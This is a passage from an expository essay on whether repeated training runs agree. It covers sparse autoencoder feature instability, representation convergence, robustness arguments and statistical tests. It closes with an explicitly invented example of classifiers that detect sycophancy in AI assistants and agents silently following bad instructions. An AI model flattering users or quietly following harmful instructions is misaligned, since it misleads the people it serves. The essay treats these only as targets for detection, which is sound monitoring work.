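A randomly chosen 450-dimensional space would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so a high overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable features from their directions alone. It worked about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7. If a tenth of features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score 0.18.

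A reproducible region doesn't by itself rule out noise, because if the data determine some directions only weakly, estimates will scatter along those directions in every run. The better evidence against noise is that the share of unstable features levelled off with longer training.

### Twenty features in a plane

To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were ordinary directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 ordinary features almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly.

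Different combinations of features in a plane can have the same sum. A step of length one at 0° plus another at 120° ends at the same point as a single step of length one at 60°. An SAE can't distinguish one active feature from two using the sum alone.

However, rotated axes within the plane probably don't explain the whole result. If the 20 learned directions stayed in the plane and spread around it, nearly every one would have a neighbour in another run within the 46° that the threshold allows. Many of them must point partly out of the plane. Still, the subspaces of different runs overlapped clearly more than random subspaces would.

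In this experiment there were true directions to find, and the data still contained some information about them. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations in which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, subtracted the contribution of the ordinary features, and sorted the remainders into 20 groups with *k*-means. The centres of these groups were closer to the true directions than the SAE's own features were. But when the researchers put the improved directions into the SAE and retrained its encoder, the SAE reconstructed the data no better than before. This is what underdetermination predicts, because the training objective did not favour directions closer to the true ones.

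Gerasimov and colleagues present the subspaces as evidence for one cause of instability, and say they haven't proved that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The clustering method also requires the number of hidden directions, which nobody knows for a language model.

### How much the unstable features matter

The researchers also set the activations of *N* randomly chosen stable features to zero and measured how well the SAE still rebuilt GPT-2's activations. They then did the same with 4*N* unstable features. They used more unstable features to compensate for these being active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features, and less often strongly active. By frequency alone, 4*N* unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often in total as *N* stable ones.

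Removing the stable features still did far more damage than removing the unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers substituted the rebuilt activations. Unstable features therefore matter little on average over ordinary text, but one could still matter for a rare kind of input.

Unstable features also tend to track spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature and kept the explanations that accurately predicted when the feature would be active. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" was more common for stable features, appearing in 32.0% of their explanations and 4.1% of those for unstable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on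 "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

Paulo and Belrose found that some unmatched features have accurate explanations. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether it would be active on a text, where guessing would give 50%. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.10. They chose this example for its high score, and features found in more runs had better explanations on average. But a significant fraction of the features found in only one of nine runs also had high scores, so any single run probably misses some patterns that a person would recognise.

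### An untrained network

A good explanation is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and many of the features still had explanations that scored highly. This can happen because even an untrained network's activations depend on the words it receives, so a feature can track a word or a fragment of one.

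Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, SAEs trained on the normal GPT-2 had many stable features, while most features of those trained on the random network were unstable. A researcher who looked only at explanations could have missed this difference.

The control also weakens the case for Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features. The court-citation feature clearly tracks a pattern in the text, but its explanation score can't show that the language model uses that pattern. The control shows that stability depends heavily on what training has done to the network, but it doesn't prove that the model uses every stable feature.

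### Concepts that are not single directions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many disagreements between SAEs come from looking for the wrong kind of object, a single direction for each concept. The days of the week may form a loop in activation space, and colours may form a curved surface. If so, the question of which single direction represents the day of the week has no correct answer.

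They examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations for sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a date. The activations for similar values lay close together along smooth curves. To test whether the model uses this arrangement, they moved its activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the related answers also changed smoothly, which is good evidence that the curves affect the model's behaviour.

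An SAE can represent such a curve in several ways. If the curve fits in a three-dimensional space, three features that are always available could describe every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The SAE can instead tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. They trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found a mixture that they call dilution, in which many overlapping features together represent the curve. Rebuilding a curve took far more features than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that repeated every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade.

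Many tilings fit the same curve, so two runs could learn different ones and both be right. Bhalla and colleagues propose that this explains instability, but in their main experiments they compared SAEs of different types and sizes, not different seeds. They did not show that the features for days, colours or years are the ones that fail to reappear. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the unstable features were mostly about spelling, so tiling may explain only some of them.

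Reproducible subspaces don't distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict them. A reproducible subspace could contain true directions that the SAEs failed to find, like the 20 in the synthetic experiment, or a continuous curve, which has no privileged directions. Looking at the leftover activations themselves could help, since they should gather around separate centres in the first case and spread along the curve in the second. Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about geometry, and describe their use of the word "manifold" for these shapes as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

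They also tried to recover whole curves from SAEs by finding features that are active together more or less often than their frequencies would predict. This grouped the features for temperature and those for colours, and found an unexpected group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions did not reveal these groups. They consider the method an unreliable workaround because many features respond to more than one concept.

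### The case for single features

Peng and colleagues propose instead that language models do build their representations from individual features, and that an SAE recovers the most common ones first. They proved, under assumptions like those of the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues cite, that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs to describe the activations exactly.

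Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist. They therefore tested whether SAEs trained on different collections of text share the features that are common in both collections, as they should if the features belong to the model. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs, compared with at most 15% for PCA. This is hard to explain if all SAE features are arbitrary, but many of them still could be. The experiments also used models that turn a whole text into one vector, and these models may be organised differently from the inner layers of GPT-2 or Llama.

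Even this theory leaves some directions undetermined. Suppose "food" has the direction (1, 0), "potato" has (0, 1), and every text about potatoes is also about food, so a potato text has the activation (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild (1, 1) as (1, 0) + (0, 1), or as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−2, 1). The potato direction (−2, 1) has a similarity of only 0.45 to (0, 1) and would count as unmatched, although both potato features are active on exactly the same texts. Comparing the texts on which the features are active would show that they match.

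### One dictionary, different activations

The opposite can happen too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries, reconstruct the data equally well, and still use different features for the same input. Their proof relies on a plane with spare directions. Suppose a dictionary contains these four:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8)

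The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first feature plus 1.4 times the second. It is also exactly the third feature plus the fourth. These two descriptions have no features in common, but each uses only two, so a TopK SAE limited to two active features could learn either description.

The problem disappears when the features that occur in the data are distinct enough. Nelson and colleagues state this as a condition on lengths. Take the features that are active on either of two inputs. For any list of activations *z* that uses only those features, the rebuilt vector *Dz* must have nearly the same length as *z*:

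(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

In the example, subtracting one description from the other gives *z* = (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1). *z* has a length of about 2.4, but *Dz* is zero, so the condition fails for every δ below 1.

When the condition does hold for all the features that two encoders use, it limits how far their activations can differ. If each encoder reconstructs an input to within a distance *e*, their reconstructions are at most 2*e* apart, so their activations differ by at most 2*e*/√(1 − δ), or about 0.22 when *e* = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. Nelson and colleagues proved a broader result that does not assume a shared dictionary. If reconstruction is good, the condition holds, and the data contain varied enough combinations and strengths of features, two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from order and sign. While checking the proof by computer, they found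 that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

They then tried to build SAEs that meet the conditions. They first allowed negative activations, so that one feature can cover a direction and its opposite. They next added a penalty for violating the length condition, and finally an encoder that refines its answer in five steps. With 40 active features per input, the results on Pythia-160M were:

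| Version | Reconstruction error | Average similarity of directions | Active features in common (of 40, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 23 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 31 |
| Length penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 28 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 22 |

The version that reconstructed best agreed least between runs. On artificial data with randomly chosen directions, the same five-step version was almost perfectly repeatable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement on real models comes mainly from optimisation, but say the SAEs may also be too small.

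In the artificial data, agreement between runs also depended heavily on the encoder. When negative activations were allowed but the encoder was still the usual one-step kind, dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.935, but two runs shared only about 26 of their 40 active features. With a slower search algorithm applied to the same dictionaries, they shared about 38. A study that compared only the dictionaries would have missed this disagreement.

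These results all concern repeatability, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the model's real features. It is necessary because two runs that find different features can't both have found the one true set. It isn't sufficient because repeated runs can agree on the wrong thing, as when the truth probes all followed Alice's opinion rather than the truth. Nelson and colleagues don't claim that an SAE meeting their condition has found the true causes of the data, or that it would stay repeatable on inputs unlike its training data.

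### Whether more consistent features are truer

If several dictionaries fit equally well, a researcher can make runs agree by adding a rule that picks one of them. The L1 penalty may do this in ReLU SAEs, much as a squared penalty picks one of several probes that fit equally well. This would help explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs so stable despite their poorer reconstruction.

The food example shows how such a rule can pick the wrong features. With the true directions, "food" and "potato", a text about potatoes has a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary that replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71) needs only one feature for that text, with an activation of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the text exactly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty, so every run that reached the lowest loss would learn it. Those runs would agree on a "food" feature that is inactive on texts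 about potatoes. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem from earlier work, in which a feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can detect. Runs of one type share the same assumptions, so agreement between runs can't test the assumptions.

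Archetypal SAEs are stable mostly because their runs start from identical points. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of activations from the training data. *Ablating Archetypes* distinguishes stability, where runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that start far apart move together. With random starting directions, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries for Pythia-160M fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence. The restriction also reduced explained variance from 0.937 to 0.758 in a related experiment.

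The same paper identifies a problem with measuring similarity when activations lie far from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. On Pythia-160M, the *k*-means centres used for archetypal SAEs had an average similarity to one another of 0.36 before this subtraction and almost zero after it. Any method that keeps features near the average activation would therefore have looked more stable than it was.

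Despite these criticisms, a relaxed version of the archetypal method did well on other tests. Fel and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries contained directions useful for classifying images and whether they could separate artificial mixtures of images. Those tests are more direct evidence of whether the features are real than stability is.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) derives a less arbitrary rule from what a feature is supposed to do. If an activation is exactly *a* times a feature's decoder direction *d*, the encoder should return *a*. Leaving aside the bias terms, this requires *w* · *d* = 1, where *w* is the feature's encoder vector. In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 1 for many features but near 0 for many others. Aligned training adds a multiple of *d* to *w* so that the product is exactly 1. For *d* = (1, 0), for instance, it changes *w* = (0.4, 0.3)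 to (1, 0.3).

Across the dictionary sizes that Brzozowski and Chung tested on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the rule generally improved reconstruction. It also made the dictionaries of different runs more similar and almost eliminated features that are never active. The better reconstruction suggests that the rule does more than break ties. But part of the gain in similarity may come from having fewer inactive features, which tend to match poorly across runs.

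Another test measured whether the features separate concepts that occur together. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from data in which profession and gender are linked, and the researcher then removes the features for gender. On Pythia, this removal worked better with aligned SAEs than with ordinary ones at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, ordinary SAEs were slightly better when at most about 110 features were active at once, and aligned SAEs were better above that.

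Gerasimov and colleagues raised consistency without changing the training objective. They pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so features can be stable without making reconstruction much worse. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights. However, the further training made some of the pooled features less likely to reappear, which suggests that less reproducible directions help reconstruction. The method requires training several SAEs first, and it would keep any mistake that all of them share.

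So far, more consistent SAEs have not been reliably better at isolating known concepts. The pooled SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary one at identifying a concept from a single feature (0.673 against 0.656), but slightly lower at removing misleading correlations (0.258 against 0.269). Nelson and colleagues' most repeatable version scored lower than TopK on both kinds of test (0.906 against 0.909 for identifying concepts, and 0.330 against 0.381 for removing correlations). They suggest that the removal test may favour TopK because the test sets features to zero, and zero more clearly means that a concept is absent when activations can't be negative.

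## How to tell the explanations apart, and how much agreement is worth

SAE runs can become more consistent without becoming better at isolating known concepts, and truth probes can agree on the wrong concept. Agreement between runs is still evidence that a structure is real, but that evidence is weaker the more often the runs would agree even if the structure weren't real.

### Agreement as evidence

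A shared artefact is anything that makes runs agree when the structure isn't real, such as a misleading cue in the training data or an objective that favours one arbitrary solution. If the only alternatives are a real structure and an artefact, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the structure is real once the runs have agreed:

P(real | agree) = P(agree | real) P(real) / [P(agree | real) P(real) + P(agree | artefact) P(artefact)]

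Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and runs agree 90% of the time when the structure is real:

| Chance of agreement under an artefact | Probability the structure is real if runs agree | Probability the structure is real if runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If an artefact would produce agreement 70% of the time, agreement barely moves the probability that the structure is real from its starting value of 0.50, while disagreement halves it. If an artefact would produce agreement only 20% of the time, agreement is fairly good evidence that the structure is real.

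Training more seeds may not help. If the data contain a cue that every run learns, a hundred runs are as likely to agree as two, so the chance of agreement on an artefact stays at 70%. If each run instead had an independent 70% chance of learning the artefact, ten runs would all learn it only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and agreement among ten would raise the probability that the structure is real to 0.97.

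### Robustness and independent failure

Philosophers of science call this the problem of robustness. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. If each of *m* methods fails independently with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *p*ᵐ. Three methods that each fail 30% of the time would all fail only 2.7% of the time. A chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer, because every step has to succeed. Twenty independent steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed only 36% of the time.

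According to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), journal reviewers often hold back a paper until its authors reach the same result in another way.

Wimsatt warns that robustness is illusory when the methods only seem independent. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models in 1978, and almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection overwhelmed selection between individuals. The models differed in most of their assumptions, but every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all five. Each of these assumptions made group selection look weaker. Training runs that differ only in their seed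 have far more in common than Wade's twelve models did.

Using different methods doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be independent enough for an argument from robustness. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that a model's result doesn't need an assumption if it survives a change to it, but the result may still depend on a false assumption that all the models share.

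Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He saw the same motion with other pollens, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause. He then saw it with powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments had nearly everything else in common, so many faults could have affected all of them, but they were still informative because each change eliminated a rival explanation.

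Schupbach argues that a new method adds support when the favoured hypothesis would explain getting the same result again and a rival hypothesis would explain a failure to get it. This criterion is easier to apply to training runs than requiring independence, because a researcher only has to name a rival and find a change that should alter the result if the rival is true. A second seed tests whether the first result was a fluke of the starting weights, and a fiftieth seed tests that same rival again.

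A well-chosen change to the experiment can provide more evidence than many additional seeds. Suppose agreement between seeds has raised the probability that a structure is real to 0.56, and the researcher then repeats the analysis on data from another source. If a real structure would reappear 80% of the time and an artefact of the first data set would reappear 10% of the time, finding the structure again raises the probability to 0.91.

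### Whether different networks converge

Agreement between networks with different designs, data and objectives should count for more than agreement between seeds. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to each other. The representations of better language models also matched those of vision models more closely.

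"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it finds the nearest other pictures in the vision model's representation and the nearest captions to its caption in the language model's, then calculates the share in common. The score rises with the language model's ability but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper leaves open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. It also gives other possible causes of convergence: researchers may prefer systems that resemble human thinking, and they tend to build what runs well on the available hardware.

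*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that width and depth both inflate the similarity scores of larger models. Width is the number of coordinates in a representation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure based on the similarities between all pairs of inputs, gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the ratio of coordinates to inputs. Depth inflates scores because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

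Their correction shuffles which caption belongs to which picture and repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is:

calibrated score = max[(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

If the observed score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that they are converging on the overall geometry. They say this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

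Three further papers from 2026 disagree about what the networks share. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across models, using larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while the overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail.

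*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found convergence on a global scale as well. It linked all the items in each model into the shortest possible network, then compared which items were directly linked across models. Better models had more links in common, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to all of these studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88% of the shared links in such networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing links mostly repeats a local measurement. The ten nearest neighbours are also closer together in a larger collection, so Koepke and colleagues' test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation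 between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, using the original study's preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

Given these results, asking whether networks agree is too vague. Two representations can have the same nearest neighbours but rank more distant items differently, or rank all distances the same way but differ in the distances themselves. Networks may also share a structure that has little effect on what they do. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that a probe could transfer information about whether an answer was correct from one language model to another with 66% accuracy, but that removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measured alignment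 may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

### Checking that there is a disagreement to explain

Researchers should start with the easiest tests, because some disagreements come only from how the runs are compared. They should match clusters or features across runs before comparing them, compare the gaps between reward scores rather than the scores themselves, and reverse a truth probe's answers if that improves the match. If the runs then agree, the original disagreement doesn't need to be explained by noise, underdetermination or an ill-posed target.

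Matching can mislead if it is so flexible that unrelated networks pass. A difference can also be harmless in the analysis but matter in use. For example, the free constant in reward models matters when an engineer takes the lower of two models' scores. The researcher should choose the criterion for agreement before seeing the results, because a pair of runs may pass a weak criterion and fail a stricter one.

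To interpret the remaining agreement, a researcher needs a null and a ceiling. The null is the agreement expected by chance, which can be estimated by shuffling labels or, as Lim and colleagues did with SAEs, by rotating one dictionary. The ceiling is the agreement between two measurements of the same run. If the null is 0.20, the ceiling is 0.70 and the observed agreement is 0.60, the observed agreement is 80% of the way from the null to the ceiling. A result close to the ceiling suggests that most of the disagreement is measurement noise.

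The null has to repeat every choice in the analysis, such as picking the best layer, or it will be too low. It also needs enough shuffles, because with only 19 the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If several items come from one conversation, shuffling them separately removes the real dependence between them and can make chance agreement look significant. Beating the null is also a low standard when there are many items, because even a tiny overlap can be far above chance.

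### Separating noise from underdetermination

Noise should shrink as the experiment grows, but the researcher has to enlarge one thing at a time. A larger test set helps determine whether differences in overall scores are luck, as Jordan showed by comparing two halves of a test set. It doesn't reduce the share of inputs on which two runs differ. Reducing that share takes more training data or, if the runs stopped too early, longer training.

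Suppose two runs disagree on 12% of inputs after training on 10,000 examples and on 9% after 40,000. If the part due to noise halves each time the data quadruple, noise accounted for 6 of the original 12 points, and the other 6 will remain however much data is added. Disagreement at 160,000 examples should then be 7.5%. A third measurement is needed to test the assumption, because a curve of this form can fit any two points.

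If disagreement between runs levels off above zero, that favours underdetermination as the explanation, unless some runs are stuck at worse solutions. If it falls to zero, that favours noise, though the runs may still be converging on one side of a contested question.

To check for stuck runs, the researcher can compare losses on the same held-out examples. If one run is reliably better, poor optimisation explains at least part of the disagreement, and keeping the best run may help. If the losses tie, a stress test can show whether the runs have learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues recommend basing the test on a "contract", an explicit, falsifiable statement of how the model should behave. One contract might be that replacing a name in a message never changes a toxicity verdict. If only some of the tied runs break the contract, that favours underdetermination.

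Small stress tests exaggerate differences between runs. If ten equally good runs each have an 80% chance of getting any item right, with independent errors, their scores on 100 items have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst would typically be about 12 points apart. Testing the runs again on new items of the same kind would show whether their ranking persists.

### Looking for an ill-posed target

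Runs may agree about a group of items while disagreeing about its members. Two SAEs can describe the same subspace with different features, and two reward models can give high scores to the same style of answer but rank different examples of it highest. Agreement about the group is evidence against pure noise as the explanation for the disagreement. It suggests either that several solutions divide up the group equally well, or that the researcher is looking for the wrong kind of object, such as a single direction for a concept that lies along a curve.

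This test should compare the measured overlap with the overlap between random subspaces of the same size, since large subspaces overlap by chance. Comparing when features are active can also reveal matches that are missed by comparing their directions.

The most direct way to test whether the target is ill-posed is to compare the runs with human labels. If runs disagree on items that people agree about, as with the toxicity classifiers, this suggests the problem is in the learner. If people disagree too, the researcher should check for labeling mistakes, clarify the instructions and ask again before concluding that there is no correct answer. The test can mislead when people agree because they share a mistake.

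Comparing a model's loss with the best attainable loss can show whether the model has learned how people's answers split, which its verdicts alone don't show. If 80% of people would answer "yes" to a question, no prediction can have an average loss below 0.50 nats on their answers. A model near that limit has captured the split, even though many of its verdicts will contradict someone. If the loss is well above the limit, disagreement between people doesn't fully explain it. The model may be overconfident, or the answer format may be unable to represent the votes, as when the votes form a cycle but the model has to give a ranking. Estimating the limit from a few votes per item makes it look lower than it is, because small groups are often unanimous by chance.

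### Varying something other than the seed

The last test is to change whatever could be producing a shared artefact. For a reward model that may be the pretrained model, for a deception probe the wording of the instruction, and for an SAE the dictionary size. To choose what to change, a researcher following Schupbach's account lists the rival explanations and looks for a change after which each rival predicts a different result.

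A structure that survives several such changes is more likely to be real. If it disappears, either the earlier agreement depended on something the runs shared, or the change altered what was being measured. For example, a probe trained on lies told under pressure may differ from one trained on role-play because these are different kinds of deception, not because either probe is an artefact. Even a structure that survives every change may not be one the model uses. To test that, the researcher has to alter the structure inside the model and see whether the output changes.

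### How many runs to train

If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The same formula limits what a researcher can conclude from never seeing it:

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs trained without seeing it | Highest share still plausible (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
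| 50% | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 20% | 14 | 5 | 45% |
| 10% | 29 | 10 | 26% |
| 5% | 59 | 50 | 6% |

Three to five seeds, the usual number in published experiments, will reveal an even split but can easily miss a failure that affects one run in five. If none of five runs shows the failure, it could still affect 45% of runs.

Small samples also give poor estimates of spread. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, if five runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the true value goes from 0.6 to 2.9 points. With ten runs it goes from 0.7 to 1.8. Comparing every pair of runs doesn't remove this problem. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one odd run affects a fifth of the comparisons.

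Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable when two independently trained models meet a chosen criterion with at least a chosen probability. The number of runs should depend on the decision the results will inform. An engineer who will deploy the model from one run needs to know how often runs fail. Someone who only wants to know whether a method can produce two different solutions may need just two runs.

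### An invented example: a sycophancy classifier

All the figures in this example are invented. A company wants to detect sycophancy, in which an AI assistant tells users what they want to hear. An engineer fine-tunes one pretrained model with ten seeds on 10,000 labelled chat replies. The ten classifiers average 91% accuracy on held-out replies, and two runs disagree on 8% of them. On transcripts of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, two runs disagree on 22%.

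As with the toxicity classifiers, comparing two runs doesn't reveal the errors they share. Here both runs are wrong on 9 − 8/2 = 5% of held-out replies, more than half of each run's errors. If every agent transcript has a correct label, the average error rate on the transcripts is at least 11%, half the disagreement rate.

The engineer then changes one thing at a time:

| Version | Disagreement on held-out chat replies (%) | Disagreement on agent transcripts (%) |
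|---|---|---|
| Original runs with a cutoff of 0.5 | 8 | 22 |
| Original runs, each flagging the same share | 8 | 18 |
| Four times as much chat data, same share flagged | 5 | 17 |
| Original data plus 1,000 targeted examples, same share flagged | 8 | 9 |

Setting each run's cutoff so that it flags 20% of the agent transcripts removes 4 percentage points of disagreement. Those 4 points are harmless only if the company resets each cutoff before use. If two runs each flagged a random 20% of transcripts, they would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them, so 18% disagreement is better than chance but far from consistent. Evaluating one run twice changes only 0.2% of its verdicts, which rules out measurement noise as the main cause.

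Increasing the training data to 40,000 chat replies raises accuracy on held-out replies to 93% and reduces disagreement from 8% to 5%, so part of the original disagreement was noise. The share of replies that two runs both get wrong barely changes, from 5% to 4.5%. Disagreement on agent transcripts falls by only one point, and training for longer has no further effect.

The original runs' losses on held-out replies are tied within their standard errors. The engineer then deletes compliments from 500 agent transcripts without changing what the agent agreed to do. Six runs now classify about 4% of the transcripts differently, and four classify about 30% differently. This is underdetermination, because assistants in the chat data that gave in to a user nearly always flattered the user too, so a classifier could rely on either cue. With only ten runs, four of which rely on compliments, the share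 of all possible runs that do so could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

**Groups of transcripts.** The company also wants to compare two versions of its assistant. All ten runs flag the newer version less often, including the six that mostly ignore compliments, so the comparison between versions is more dependable than the classification of any one transcript.

**Human labels.** Five people label each of 300 randomly chosen agent transcripts. At least four agree on 240, and they split three to two on the other 60. Two runs disagree on 15% of the clear transcripts and 30% of the divided ones, so the clear ones account for two thirds of the overall 18% disagreement. On the clear transcripts, the six runs that mostly ignore compliments are 90% accurate and the other four are 74% accurate. The standard error for the difference between two such runs is about 3 points, so the 16-point gap is too large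 to be luck.

When people label a transcript again, they repeat their first answer 95% of the time. Slips at that rate would produce a three-to-two split on fewer than 1% of transcripts, but 20% split that way. Many of these splits concern agents that silently follow a bad instruction. After the company adds a rule for this case and five new people label the 60 split transcripts, 20 remain divided, or about 7% of the original 300. The runs' average loss against the original votes on the 60 transcripts is 1.1 nats, while the lowest attainable is 0.67. The runs are too confident on these transcripts, so their scores are a poor guide to where people will disagree.

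**A different pretrained model and new examples.** Three of five runs based on another pretrained model also rely on compliments, which suggests the chat data is the source. The engineer adds 1,000 chats that contain only one of the two cues, such as politely refusing to agree or bluntly giving in. None of ten retrained runs relies on compliments, although the true share could be as high as 26%. Disagreement on agent transcripts falls from 18% to 9%.

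Of the original 22 points, 4 came from cutoffs and about 9 from the flattery cue. The other 9 include some noise, some transcripts that people still disagree on, and perhaps other cues nobody has tested.

The company decides not to use any of the original classifiers on agents. It uses five of the retrained runs to compare versions of the assistant and to choose transcripts for human review, but not to block an agent automatically. Reviewers see every transcript on which the five runs disagree. They also see a random sample of those on which the runs agree, because that is the only way to find errors that all five share. Reviewers can mark a transcript as disputed so that it doesn't have to be given a single label in the next training set.
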